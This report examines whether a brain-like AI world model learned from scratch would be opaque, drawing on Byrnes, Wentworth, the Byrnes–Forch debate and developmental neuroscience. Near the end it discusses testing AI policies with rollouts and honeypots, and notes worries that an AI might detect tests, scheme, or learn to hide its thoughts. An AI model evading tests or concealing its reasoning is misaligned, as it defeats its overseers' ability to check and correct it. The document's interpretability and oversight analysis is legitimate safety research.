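# Does learning from scratch make a cortex-like world model opaque?

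## What the claim says and the terms it uses

People depend on the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, to recognize objects, speak and plan. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues that the human cortex starts with no useful knowledge and learns its whole picture of the world within one lifetime. A brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that uses the brain's main principles of learning and reasoning, would do the same. After training, it would have an enormous number of concepts, and nobody would have written down what any of them meant.

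Byrnes gave an example in 2026, in the discussion below his post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). In his example, the AI stores its knowledge as a graph with 10 million nodes and a billion connections. One entry is "NODE 1984357 implies NODE 9238572 with strength 0.16209", which means roughly that a certain brand of tire often goes with a certain style of hubcap. A programmer who opened the file would see only the numbers, because the learning algorithm created the nodes and set the strength of the link without anyone typing "tire" or "hubcap".

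The argument combines two claims. The first is that the cortex starts out useless and has to learn everything it later does. The second is that people cannot simply read what such a learner has stored. Either could be true without the other. Large language models also start from random numbers, so researchers can test the second claim on them even if Byrnes is wrong about the cortex. And a cortex with plenty of inborn knowledge might be just as hard to read.

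### World models, random starts and labels

Most of the human cortex has six layers of neurons, and a few older parts, such as the hippocampus, have about three. Some areas deal mainly with vision, others with sound, movement or language. Neurons pass signals to one another across synapses, and experience strengthens or weakens those connections.

A world model is the learned store of concepts and relations that a brain or an AI uses to predict and plan. Someone who sees a cup tip over expects the water to fall out because of their world model. Researchers use the phrase loosely. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a “World Model”?* (2025) describes heated conversations in which it is unclear what people are arguing about, and distinguishes modeling the process that generates the data from superficially mimicking the data. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), Google DeepMind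 and OpenAI are betting that a world model will form by itself, given enough video, simulation and text, while Yann LeCun of Meta thinks that a new kind of architecture is necessary. The magazine also lists better interpretability among the possible benefits of a robust and verifiable world model. Byrnes expects a world model to be hard to interpret if nobody has taken steps to make it verifiable.

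An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Before training, engineers usually set the weights at random (random initialization), so the network's first outputs are useless. Training then repeats a small step many times. Each step compares the network's output with the desired output, calculates which way each weight should move to reduce the error, and moves it slightly. Programmers write this procedure but don't choose the final weights.

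The transformer is the type of neural network used in large language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets every position in the text draw information from other positions, and a further step then transforms each position's list separately. During its main phase of training, the transformer learns to predict the next token. If it comes to represent anything about tires and hubcaps, it does so because that helped with prediction.

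In the comparison with the brain, a unit is any element of a model: a neuron, a node in a graph, or a latent variable (a quantity that the model infers and nobody observes directly). A label is a description in human language of what a unit stands for. Training does not need labels, because it adjusts weights to reduce error, whether or not any English word matches the result.

Cyc is a database of common-sense facts that was written by hand rather than learned from scratch. The work took a team more than 1,000 person-years over more than 35 years, and people can read every entry because people wrote them. Byrnes valued Cyc for this in *Let's buy out Cyc for use in AGI interpretability systems*, a post he has since marked as outdated. Ordinary words are too ambiguous to serve as labels without further work, so he had in mind hundreds of thousands of precise labels, such as "friend-in-the-Quaker-sense",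 and assumed that a human would have to write them.

### Three levels of readability

This report separates three tasks in reading a model, because people can succeed at one and fail at another. Locating a concept means starting with something people already have a word for, such as tires, and finding where the model stores it. Labeling a unit means starting with a unit, such as node 1984357, and stating what it stands for. Explaining a use means describing which other units the concept affects when the model predicts or plans, and how the output would change without it.

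Someone who has found the tire node still knows nothing about the other 9,999,999 nodes. Byrnes pictures a plan in such a system as a list of a few thousand node numbers. Even with every node labeled, a reader could only translate that list into a few thousand English phrases, and would still have to work out what would happen if the AI carried out the plan.

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a small case in which an interpretability company both located a concept in a network and tested its use. Goodfire trained the network on the mountain car, a standard toy problem about a weak car in a valley, to predict the next image from the car's current state and a random push to the left or right. The researchers then took images with the car at different positions and plotted the list of numbers the network computed for each image as a point. The points fell along a string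 in order of the car's position, so the string was the obvious candidate for how the network represents position. To test whether the network uses it, they shifted the numbers to another place on the string and checked whether the car in the predicted image moved too. Goodfire had a great advantage because the simulated world contains only one car and the researchers knew beforehand to look for its position.

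A model is "opaque by default" if people cannot read it without extra work during or after training. The phrase does not specify how much work, and the amount may differ between locating, labeling and explaining.

### What counts as learning from scratch

Byrnes set out the part of his argument about the brain in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2022), which he last revised in January 2026. He defines a system as learning from scratch if its outputs are at first no more useful than chance and become useful only through learning within one lifetime. For an animal, useful outputs are those that improve its evolutionary fitness. For a machine, one training run counts as the lifetime. A network with random weights qualifies, and so does a blank flash drive, since nobody can retrieve information from it until some has been stored. He offers neuroscientists the example of the hippocampus,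 because the ability to recall memories doesn't help an animal until it has some. He considers the cortex a memory system too, though a very elaborate one that can store webs of interconnected patterns and query itself.

Byrnes often shortens this to "useless at birth", and adds that learning can start in the womb, where there are already sounds, movements and signals from the body to learn from. Because wiring and learning overlap in a growing brain, one reader of the post asked whether initialization ends when the first synapses form, when the brain prunes the surplus ones, or when the animal is born. Byrnes replied with a question about software. He asked whether, if someone one day writes code that does the same useful computations as the neocortex, and for the same reasons, that code might look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm. The reply suits an argument about future AI, but it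 makes the hypothesis harder to test on a real brain because it doesn't specify when an experimenter should look.

Byrnes applies the definition to what he estimates is more than 90 percent of the human brain, and he calls this portion the Learning Subsystem. It includes the whole cortex, defined broadly to take in the hippocampus and part of the amygdala, and the striatum, a set of structures beneath the cortex, also defined broadly. Together these fill about 80 percent of the brain. The cerebellum, at the back of the skull, adds about 10 percent.

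The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. On Byrnes's account, it does useful work from birth. It runs innate reflexes and supplies the signals, such as pain or the reward of eating when hungry, that direct what the other parts of the brain learn. An essay in Asterisk on Byrnes's work describes the two parts as a learner and a teacher inside the same brain. The essay is sympathetic to the theory but calls it far from validated in its details.

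Byrnes has changed which parts of the brain he counts as learning from scratch since 2022, when he put their share at 96 percent. In July 2024 he removed the pallidum, parts of which he now regards as an extension of the brainstem, and the thalamus, which helps the cortex learn but also has other functions. He also expects minor exceptions, such as a small cluster of neurons that produces a useful behavior without learning it. He has included the cortex throughout.

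### What the definition leaves to the genes

Learning from scratch is compatible with a great deal of innate structure. Byrnes lists as innate the rules by which connections change, the rules for choosing an output at a given moment, the large-scale wiring, and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the speed of learning. These settings can differ from region to region and change with age. He writes that the cortex would still learn from scratch if it ran 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 different places, though he doubts that it does. A convolutional network, a common design for recognizing images, also combines built-in structure with learning from scratch. Its designers wire it to detect patterns among neighboring pixels anywhere in the picture, which helps it find such patterns more readily, but its weights start out random and it cannot recognize anything until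 it has trained.

The hypothesis rules out inborn content, meaning connection strengths that produce useful behavior before any learning. Byrnes rejects what some researchers call "evolutionary pretraining", the idea that the cortex resembles a network that evolution has already trained and that experience only adjusts. He also expects opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who believe in innate cognitive modules, and support from connectionist modelers such as Randall O'Reilly. He suspects that most neuroscientists have never considered the question in this form.

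Byrnes's hypothesis is compatible with innate behavior, so it doesn't favor nurture over nature. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run. A learning system can even produce an innate behavior. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but has no instructions for singing one. A learning-from-scratch system could learn to sing a good song by trial and error, using the innate judgment as its guide.

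Plasticity, the brain's capacity for lasting change, includes more than learning from scratch. For example, a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus changes as the mouse wins fights, and this change makes the mouse more aggressive. Byrnes compares this to a counter in a computer program. The counter adjusts one or a few parameters, while a learning-from-scratch system may adjust millions. A learning-from-scratch system would also probably work better if someone made it larger, whereas it is hard to say what a larger counter would be. Byrnes accepts that there could be cases in between. The difference matters for readability because evolution fixed in advance what the counter counts, while the role of any one parameter in a large learned store depends on what the system learned.

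### Why Byrnes thinks it matters

Byrnes's main worry is that an AGI will try to do something its makers did not intend. If they want it to try to cure Alzheimer's disease, somebody has to write code that gives it this goal, and the code has to refer to the disease. But Byrnes argues that the AI's concept of Alzheimer's lies somewhere in a huge learned data structure that people cannot interpret because "it was never put in by humans in the first place". Early in training, the AI may not have the concept at all. The same problem arises in evolution. A desire for many descendants would help spread a person's genes, but the genome cannot specify which neurons will come to represent "descendants" in a particular person, and some people never form the concept.

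In terms of the three levels, the makers must at least locate one concept. To check that the AI's plans serve the goal, they must also explain how the AI uses that concept together with many others.

How much the example matters depends partly on which kind of AI people build. As the essay in Asterisk points out, if large language models turn out to be sufficient for general intelligence, Byrnes's picture of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. The problem of reading a learned store would remain, since transformers also have such a store.

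The 2022 post is one of fifteen in a series that Byrnes announced was complete that May, in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*. When he revised the series in January 2026, he added a subsection on interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained networks. He explains in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that he wanted to answer a number of people he had talked to who saw interpretability as a "silver bullet" for the safety of brain-like AGI. His answer rests mostly on practical objections about scale, constant change and commercial competition. He concedes that, given enough time, people could perhaps understand any given entry in the store, so his position is closer to "opaque by default" than to "unreadable".

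Some of the people Byrnes was answering believe that a brain-like world model would be easier to understand than a language model's. Byrnes does not say whether they are right. He calls the comparison a red herring, arguing that the practical objections would apply either way. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who plans to interpret the whole world model and keep the interpretation up to date. It is weaker against a plan that needs only a few concepts, such as the one for Alzheimer's disease, because whether that plan works could depend on how hard each concept is to find.

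## The argument step by step, and the debate over structured models

Byrnes's case for opacity has four premises. The cortex starts out without useful content. It stores what it learns in units that nobody has labeled. A mature world model contains millions of those units. And people cannot read an unlabeled unit without further work. If the premises are true, and an AI learns the way the cortex does, its makers will have a very large store of knowledge that they cannot yet read.

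In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes argues that people will not be able to interpret the data in the store because people never put it there. That reason is not enough on its own. Astronomers can tell what a star is made of from its light, although nobody put the information there. The lack of a human author means only that the store comes without labels. It does not settle how hard it would be to add labels afterward, or whether they would be enough to make the store interpretable.

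### Why the cortex might start without content

Some of the evidence on the cortex comes from young animals, but Byrnes also argues from the way the cortex is built. He believes that every part of it runs roughly the same algorithm, a hypothesis called cortical uniformity. Yet in an adult, different areas do very different jobs. One learning algorithm could learn all these jobs if each part received different inputs and training signals. Engineers similarly train transformers to produce text, images, music or commands for a robot. Byrnes sees no way for a uniform cortex to do such different jobs without learning them.

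The inference is reasonable, but it depends on how uniform the cortex is, which is disputed. One reader of the post pointed to differences in thickness and development between regions. Byrnes treats the differences in thickness as different settings of a single algorithm.

Byrnes also relies on pattern separation, in which the brain mixes input signals into a much larger number of random combinations. This resembles adding a very wide first layer to a neural network and never training its weights. With enough combinations, some will be useful by luck, and the next layer can learn to use those. He places this step in the cerebellum, the hippocampus and many areas of the cortex, where tiny neurons called granule cells would do the mixing. If the mixing is random, the combinations differ from one brain to the next, so evolution can't have prepared the next layer for them.

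The experimental evidence Byrnes cites is that genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of the cells that probably do this mixing. He also finds it hard to believe that a human genome of less than one gigabyte specifies the exact connections of each of the roughly 50 billion granule cells in the adult cerebellum. The reader doubted that the argument carries over to the cortex. Neighboring cells in its input layer respond to similar things, so evolution could prepare the next layer for roughly what it will receive, even if the exact connections are random.

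Pattern separation would also reduce readability. A cell that carries a random mixture of signals is unlikely to match any word, even if someone can list every signal in the mixture.

### What the random start adds

The cortex would lack labels in human language even if evolution, rather than learning, had filled it with knowledge. For example, nothing in the tissue of a mouse's brainstem identifies the innate bird-detecting circuit as a bird detector. Byrnes's remark that humans never put the content in applies equally to evolved and learned content.

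Learning from scratch does affect where things are in the brain. Mice inherit the bird detector, so a researcher who has found it in one mouse knows where to look in the next. A concept learned from a random start could be anywhere the learning algorithm might have put it, so a researcher who finds it in one brain may have to search again in another.

In the cortex, the search would at least have a starting point, because innate wiring sends signals from the eyes to some areas and from the ears to others. Sensory and motor areas also contain cortical maps, orderly arrangements in which neighboring neurons respond to similar things. The reader who doubted the argument from pattern separation noted that the same regular maps occur in species separated by as much as 64 million years of evolution.

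Picking out one node from 10 million takes roughly 23 bits of information, or the answers to 23 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. Byrnes cites a count of 180 distinguishable areas in the human cortex. If each area held an equal share of the nodes, knowing the right area would supply about 7.5 of those bits and leave about 56,000 candidates. That would help substantially with a concept closely tied to vision or movement. It would help less with a concept such as Alzheimer's disease, which draws on many kinds of knowledge and doesn't clearly belong to one area.

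### Why a unit's number carries no meaning

An artificial network without built-in areas offers even less help, because the order of its units is arbitrary. This property, called permutation symmetry, appears even in a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units between the inputs and the output. Hidden unit 1 computes 3x₁ − x₂ and hidden unit 2 computes x₁ + x₂, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The output is twice unit 1's result, minus unit 2's result. For x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the hidden units give 5 and 3, so the output is 2 × 5 − 3 = 7.

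Now swap the two hidden units and move their weights with them. Unit 1 gives x₁ + x₂ = 3, unit 2 gives 3x₁ − x₂ = 5, and the output is −3 + 2 × 5 = 7. The outputs match for every other input as well. In general, a network with one hidden layer of n units computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ)

For each unit i, wᵢ holds the incoming weights, bᵢ is a constant, σ is the rule the unit applies to its total, and aᵢ is the weight from the unit to the output. Reordering the units only reorders the terms in a sum.

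There are n! ways to order n units, or 6 for three units and more than 3.6 million for ten. Engineers usually draw the starting weights of every unit in such a layer at random from the same distribution, and the training procedure treats the units alike, so every ordering is equally likely. A unit that responds to tires, for example, is as likely to end up in one position as in another. Byrnes's graph has the same symmetry. If someone renumbered the nodes and updated the numbers in every link to match, the AI would make the same predictions.

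Specifying one ordering of 10 million units takes log₂(10,000,000!) bits. The standard approximation log₂(n!) ≈ n(log₂ n − log₂ e) gives 10,000,000 × (23.25 − 1.44), or about 218 million bits (27 megabytes). The missing index would be this size if people already had a complete list of the 10 million concepts and only needed to know which node represented each one. The figure does not measure how hard it would be to work out the index, and in practice nobody has the list either.

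The symmetry has limits. A unit keeps its connections to other units when its number changes, so those connections might identify it even though the number can't. Exact copies of a trained model also share one ordering, so if a company labeled one model and ran 100,000 copies, the same labels would fit them all until the copies began to learn separately.

### Learned models with labeled parts

A model can learn from scratch and still have labels from the beginning, if its designers fix what some of its parts mean. Engineers who build an image classifier assign one output to "tree" and another to "car" before training starts. The classifier still learns from scratch, because its weights start random. Training makes the "tree" output respond to trees, because the engineers count any other response as an error. The engineers assign no meanings to the hidden units.

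Designers can label other parts too. A model that predicts whether a sidewalk is wet might take the season from a calendar and the state of a lawn sprinkler from a sensor on its valve. Anyone can then check what the "sprinkler" variable means by looking at the valve.

Such labels can become wrong if the designers let training adjust every part of the model at once to improve the final prediction. If the sensor is sometimes faulty, the network may learn to override it when other evidence suggests that the sprinkler is on. Its predictions improve, but the "sprinkler" variable no longer matches the state of the valve, and people may struggle to work out when the network overrides the sensor. To keep the label accurate, the designers would have to restrict that part of the model to its assigned role, which might reduce performance.

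Designers can also label only what they have thought of. One way to combine hand-built and learned parts is to draw a small diagram whose nodes each stand for a huge piece of the world's state, and let learning fill in the functions that connect the nodes. People can read the diagram, but nearly everything the system has learned is inside the functions. Byrnes's argument applies to whatever the designers leave to learning, and for a general intelligence that would be most of what it knows.

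### The sprinkler diagram without its words

Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by building the world model from something more orderly than a neural network, such as a diagram of causes and probabilities. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that such diagrams look readable mainly because people have labeled them with words.

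Wentworth's example is a diagram in the style of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on the mathematics of cause and effect. It has five variables. The season affects how often it rains and how often the sprinkler runs. Rain and the sprinkler can each make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The diagram lets a computer calculate the probability of any combination of these events as a product:

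P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

Each factor after the first is the probability of one variable given its direct causes. Suppose it rains on 20 percent of days, the sprinkler runs on 50 percent of days regardless of the rain, and the sidewalk is wet whenever either happens. The sidewalk will be wet on 60 percent of days, and the chance that it rained on a wet day is 0.2 / 0.6, or one in three. If the sidewalk is wet and the sprinkler was off, it must have rained. These results agree with common sense, which makes the model seem easy to understand.

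Wentworth then replaces "season", "sprinkler", "rain" and the other words with random strings. If letters stand for those strings, the product becomes P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A) × P(D | B, C) × P(E | D), and the chance of B given D is still one in three. A computer that runs the model behaves exactly as before, because it never used the words. The same mathematics could also describe a different subject. In Wentworth's alternative, the season affects the temperature of a bedroom and how much someone exercises, both affect how well the person sleeps, and sleep affects how much work the person gets done the next day. Without the words, nobody could tell from the diagram which of the two subjects it described.

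For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting the parts of a model to things in the world. Someone who studies a neural network might find a neuron that responds reliably to trees. The equivalent task for a causal diagram is to erase the labels, choose a node and work out what it corresponds to. A node labeled "tree" might not track trees at all, and Wentworth thinks checking whether it does is just as hard as checking a neuron. He even suggests that people are lucky that neural networks are winning. Labels can persuade people that they understand a model when they don't, and because neural networks have no labels, it is obvious that nobody understands them.

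In the discussion that followed, Wentworth extended the argument to large programs written by hand. Variables in such programs can stop matching their names, which causes many ordinary bugs. This weakens Byrnes's inference from who wrote a store to whether people can read it, since people may misread even a store that people wrote.

Doubts of this kind are older than the debate about brain-like AGI. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) questioned the common assertion that linear models, which simply add up weighted inputs, are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. It also found that people wanted interpretability for different and sometimes conflicting reasons, and disagreed about what makes a model interpretable. Much of the disagreement with Wentworth also comes from these differences.

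### What structure can still offer

Several readers objected that Wentworth had reduced interpretability to labeling. One described a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. Anyone who reads the program can predict that it will fail in a leafless winter forest. The reply was that the program is not interpretable as a tree detector, because it does not reliably track trees. In terms of the three levels of readability, the program has a misleading label but is easy to explain, and the explanation is more useful than the label for predicting its mistakes.

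Another reader argued that explicit inference limits what an AI can compute. To use a causal diagram, an AI runs an inference algorithm, a fixed procedure for working out unknown probabilities from known ones. A neural network has no such built-in procedure, so its weights could implement many kinds of computation, including dangerous ones. If researchers discovered that a neural network was running a known inference algorithm on an enormous causal diagram, they would regard this as great progress, even if they could not label the diagram. Designers who use a causal diagram from the start have that knowledge without needing to discover it.

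This is a real advantage, but it comes from the inference algorithm, not from storing knowledge as a graph. A neural network is also a graph, in which each unit directly affects only certain others. As Byrnes has pointed out, people understand both a transformer's training algorithm and the steps that turn an input into an output, and only the learned content is inscrutable. The causal diagram still has an advantage because its inference steps are reasoning about probabilities, while a transformer's steps are multiplications and additions whose role in any reasoning people have yet to discover.

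A researcher in probabilistic programming, where models are programs with random steps, argued instead that a learned program may have a readable structure even if its variable names are meaningless. This is possible because its designers choose the building blocks from which the learning algorithm assembles it. For example, one system models measurements over time by combining components such as a linear trend, a repeating cycle and a sudden change. Once it has learned a model of a particular series, people can check whether that model contains a cycle. The researcher also expected that language models could suggest meaningful variable names, since others had begun to use them to make deliberately obscured code readable.

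Byrnes accepted that this works for small models, such as one that generates handwritten characters, but doubted that it would work for a model of the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated. He asked how anyone would automatically find English labels for the intuitions the physicist Edward Witten uses in mathematics, or those Martin Luther King Jr. used in writing a speech.

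The researcher replied with examples of large models that people can read: the Unity game engine for simulating a physical world, Pixar's software for calculating how light forms an image, and an epidemic simulator. Perhaps no single person understands the whole of any one of them, but they show that a large model can be readable if each part is limited to a job that people understand. However, people designed these programs, and the researcher acknowledged that methods for generating such programs automatically were in their infancy. The examples therefore don't show that a learning algorithm would produce parts that are as well organized.

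The writer Gwern proposed a rule that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. Byrnes thought this was an exaggeration, because the model of handwriting is useful. He proposed instead that such a model is too simple to be sufficient for AGI. Neither offered a proof, and the large hand-built simulators count against Gwern's stronger rule.

### Counting the unlabeled parameters

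Byrnes agreed with the main point of Wentworth's post but thought its title went too far. He compared a deep learning system that has N unlabeled parameters with a probabilistic program that does the same task and has M unlabeled parameters, where M may well be much smaller than N. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the probabilistic program is clearly easier to interpret. But if M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, people can't interpret either system in practice, though the deep learning system may still be harder to interpret.

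The ratio of N to M is 1,000 in both cases. A 1,000-fold reduction is valuable when it makes a model small enough for humans to understand, and Byrnes thinks it would not be enough for an AGI. His comparison also explains part of his disagreement with Wentworth, who compares one unlabeled node with one unlabeled neuron and finds no difference. Byrnes instead compares whole systems that can do the same job, and in that comparison the more compact system has an advantage.

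It is uncertain whether M would be much smaller. One reader expected flexible probabilistic programs to need about as many parameters as deep learning. This reader thought the number would fall a great deal only if the modelers understood a process well enough to rule out most possibilities, as in a physics experiment, or if the data were so noisy that a simple model captured everything worth capturing. Common-sense knowledge about tires, etiquette and other people fits neither case well.

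On some tasks, structure removes the problem completely. Researchers have found that a neural network can learn arithmetic with remainders, the kind used on a clock face, by combining waves in a roundabout way. In Python, the same calculation takes one short line. When someone raised this example, Byrnes replied that the Python version has no unlabeled parameters, and that no system could achieve this on a real-world task. He proposed a fairer comparison, between an image classifier with 100 million weights and one that consists of 5 million lines of Python with a million meaningless variable names. He thought the code would be somewhat less inscrutable, but did not think the difference was huge. His opponent answered that it is easier to prove things about code, and to simplify it automatically, than to do the same with a neural network.

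A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple tests, raises the same issue. People can trace any decision back through the tree, but a tree that imitated a large language model would be so big that they would still struggle to predict its behavior in a new situation without running it. Being able to trace decisions is therefore more useful for investigating a failure than for predicting what the system will do.

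### Ten million nodes and a plan

Byrnes and Valentin Forch applied these considerations to a brain-like AI when they debated in 2026 in the comments below *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. Forch proposed combining brain-like perception with older planning methods. The AI would learn a world model much as a brain does, and it could choose actions with a method such as Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible sequences of actions and looks further ahead along the promising ones.

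Forch conceded that the world model would not be fully transparent, but he expected it to be more compact than the largest language models and closer to the way people think. He also thought it would be easier to understand than a system with a policy network (a learned network that chooses actions), because that network might store its features in superposition, as overlapping patterns.

For the sake of argument, Byrnes supposed that the world model would be compact. His example has a billion links, an average of 100 outgoing links per node, while OpenAI's 2020 transformer GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. He chose the figures in his example to make the problem concrete, not to estimate what an AGI would need. Nobody could understand even a model with a billion links by reading through it.

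He compared the advantage of a more compact model to that of being hit by an asteroid 100 kilometers across instead of one 150 kilometers across, when either would kill everyone. The comparison holds only if both models are far beyond what people can manage. If researchers could automate part of the work, they might be able to manage a model with far fewer units but not a larger one, and compactness would then matter a great deal.

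Forch's main proposal was to test a policy, the rule by which the AI chooses its actions, by running rollouts inside the world model. This would not require people to read the whole model. In a rollout, the policy picks an action in some starting situation, the world model predicts what happens next, the policy picks another action, and so on. After many rollouts, the testers would look at the results and throw out the policy if it killed 200 million people or did far more harm than people normally do in their daily lives. They could also add honeypots, situations that tempt the AI to misbehave.

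Byrnes replied that a plan in the unlabeled graph would be a long list of nodes such as 6405951, 4505739 and 3901796. He asked what procedure would reveal whether such a plan would kill 200 million people, and who would do the checking when a mind working at human speed might consult and edit its world model about five times a second.

A rollout on its own does not answer his question about the procedure, because it produces more lists of node numbers. To count the dead, the testers must already know which nodes represent people and which represent death. But rollouts would make the task smaller, because the testers would only need to locate the concepts for a few outcomes they care about and could leave most of the 10 million nodes unlabeled. They also might not need to trace every step from an action to its result, since the model would compute the consequences.

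If the world model also predicts images, the testers could watch what happens, as Goodfire's researchers did with the car in the valley. This would work best for harms that are easy to see, such as a car crash. A fraud or a plot to seize power might look like ordinary office work for months, so the testers would have to find the relevant concepts in the model instead.

Forch replied that the world model contains states and actions, not plans. A plan comes from searching over those states and actions, or is just another name for what the policy does in a given state. This corrects the idea that a plan is one long list, but Forch accepted that people would still have to find out what the states and actions mean.

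He thought this would be manageable because far fewer than 100 high-level states would be active at any moment, just as a person can imagine only a few things at once. Researchers could pick out the high-level states by changing the input slightly and seeing which states stayed the same. A state that stands for a car, for instance, should stay the same when a few pixels change. This test would separate abstract states from details, but it would not show what each state stands for. Different states could also be active from one moment to the next, so over time researchers would need to label many more states than are active at once.

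### How far to trust a rollout

Even with the right labels, a rollout shows only what the world model predicts. Another participant in the 2026 discussion pointed out that planning tends to expose a model's weaknesses. An AI that searches many plans for the highest-scoring one may choose a plan that scores well only because the model is wrong about it. Testers who run the same plan through the same model will get the same wrong prediction. To catch the error, they would need an independent model or some measure of where the first one is unreliable.

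Forch gave a modest example of a useful world model. It would predict the movements of a car and its surroundings 50 times a second and remain reliable for 30 seconds, even if someone tried to mislead it. That is a chain of 1,500 predictions about physical events, each of which engineers could compare with what happened. Byrnes had in mind an AI that founds companies and runs them for years. Its success would depend on how other people respond, and nobody could check its later predictions before letting it act.

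Elsewhere in the discussion, Byrnes also said that he expects a capable AI to notice when it is being tested and behave accordingly. If a test did reveal that an AI was scheming, its makers could delete it and train another, but he thinks the same training would produce the same result. If they used the test as a training signal instead, they might teach the AI to hide its thoughts. These objections to relying on tests would apply even to a readable world model, so they don't show that a cortex-like one is opaque.

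*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* also proposes separating a world model from the part of the AI that acts. In one version, people would use the world model directly, without any policy. It could not grow on its own, so it would stay as capable as it was when they extracted it. A fixed model is easier to study, and any labels people found for it would remain correct. Forch likewise expected that a policy could run at full speed once it had passed the test. Byrnes objects that an AI must keep learning to do anything very useful, and that its policy and world model would then change after people had examined them.

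## Experiments on developing brains: what the cortex holds before experience

If the human cortex learns from scratch, then any useful behavior that a newborn hasn't learned must come from other parts of the brain. Researchers have looked for inborn structure in the cortex by scanning newborn monkeys and human infants, rerouting nerves in ferrets, raising monkeys without letting them see faces, and growing human brain tissue in a dish. They have found a lot of it, mostly in the layout of the cortex and in its early activity. Whether this counts against Byrnes's view depends on how much of it is knowledge that an animal can use.

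### Byrnes's four lines of evidence

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes supports the hypothesis that the cortex learns from scratch with evidence from newborn behavior, the uniformity of the cortex and random wiring in its pattern-separating cells, but he relies most on how well the hypothesis explains other facts about brains and behavior. For years he has assumed it is true and tried to explain one such fact after another within that constraint. He expected a false assumption to lead quickly to a dead end, but he kept finding explanations he considers elegant. This evidence is hard for others to weigh because Byrnes both picked the facts and judged the explanations.

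Newborn behavior offers a more direct test. Byrnes cites the psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson, who wrote in 1991 that structures beneath the cortex seem to control most of what newborns perceive and do. He also cites Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond. In their view, psychologists have often credited the cortex with behavior that the brainstem produces.

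Experiments on newborns are easy to misread. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues. Newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music, so they may do it at anything that catches their attention. With older infants, learning is hard to rule out, since by Byrnes's count a three-month-old has been awake for 4 million seconds.

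The cortex's late control of the body is also weaker evidence for Byrnes's hypothesis than it seems. A cortex that cannot yet move the limbs might still contain inborn knowledge. If that knowledge became useful without any learning once the connections to the muscles had matured, the hypothesis would be false, even though the cortex did nothing useful at birth.

Byrnes argues for uniformity partly on the grounds that three-layered cortex shades gradually into six-layered cortex. A program that sorts lists can't change step by step into one that solves logic puzzles while staying useful at every step, but a neural network can still learn if someone adds or removes a few units at a time. The gradual change in the cortex therefore fits a single algorithm with varying settings. It doesn't settle how strong the connections are at the start, because one algorithm could have a different head start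 in each area.

Random wiring would rule out such a head start. Suppose there are four signals, for "large", "moving", "overhead" and "loud", and each pattern-separating cell receives one of the six possible pairs at random and fires when both signals are present. If the genes connected cell 1 to an escape circuit, this would help an animal whose cell 1 happened to detect things that are both moving and overhead. On average, five animals out of six would have a cell 1 that detects a different pair, and would run away from that instead. Each animal therefore has to learn which of its own pattern-separating cells go with danger, and Byrnes concludes that this would remain true however much evolution favored a faster start.

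He also suggests why random mixing might have evolved. Engineers train networks with many layers by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to the final error. It is unclear whether neurons can do anything similar. Training a single layer is much easier, and putting a layer of random mixtures before it gives it more combinations of the inputs to learn from.

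The reader who doubted in 2022 that this argument applies to the cortex cited cortical maps, but also said that connections from the cortex's input layer to the layers above it are not random, because they attach to particular parts of the receiving neuron and neighboring synapses tend to be active together. The reader conceded that learning might produce this order. But some areas of the cortex have no pattern-separating granule cells, so the argument is weakest for the part of the brain where most of the world model would be.

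### Rerouted nerves and unseen faces

In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, neurons that prefer lines at the same angle cluster together, and the clusters form an orderly map. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) studied ferrets that had surgery early in life so that their eyes sent signals into the auditory pathway. Neurons in these ferrets' auditory cortex responded to what the animals saw. They also clustered by the angle they preferred, though the map was less orderly than in normal visual cortex.

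Evolution can't have stored the line detectors that develop in the auditory cortex after surgeons connect it to the eyes, because that tissue doesn't normally receive visual input. The tissue must be able to organize itself around whatever input it receives, as Byrnes's hypothesis requires. But according to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024), rerouted visual input still conforms to the inherent organization of the auditory cortex. Line detectors are also far simpler than most of the concepts in an adult's world model.

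Faces are a harder case for Byrnes, because recognizing them matters so much to primates that evolution might well have prepared the cortex for it. Adult macaques have several face patches, each with hundreds of thousands of neurons that respond more to faces than to other objects. The patches are in much the same places in every monkey, which led some researchers to think they are innate. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* reports repeated scans of four infant monkeys that grew up with their mothers and saw faces all the time. The patches were missing at first and emerged over the first five or six months.

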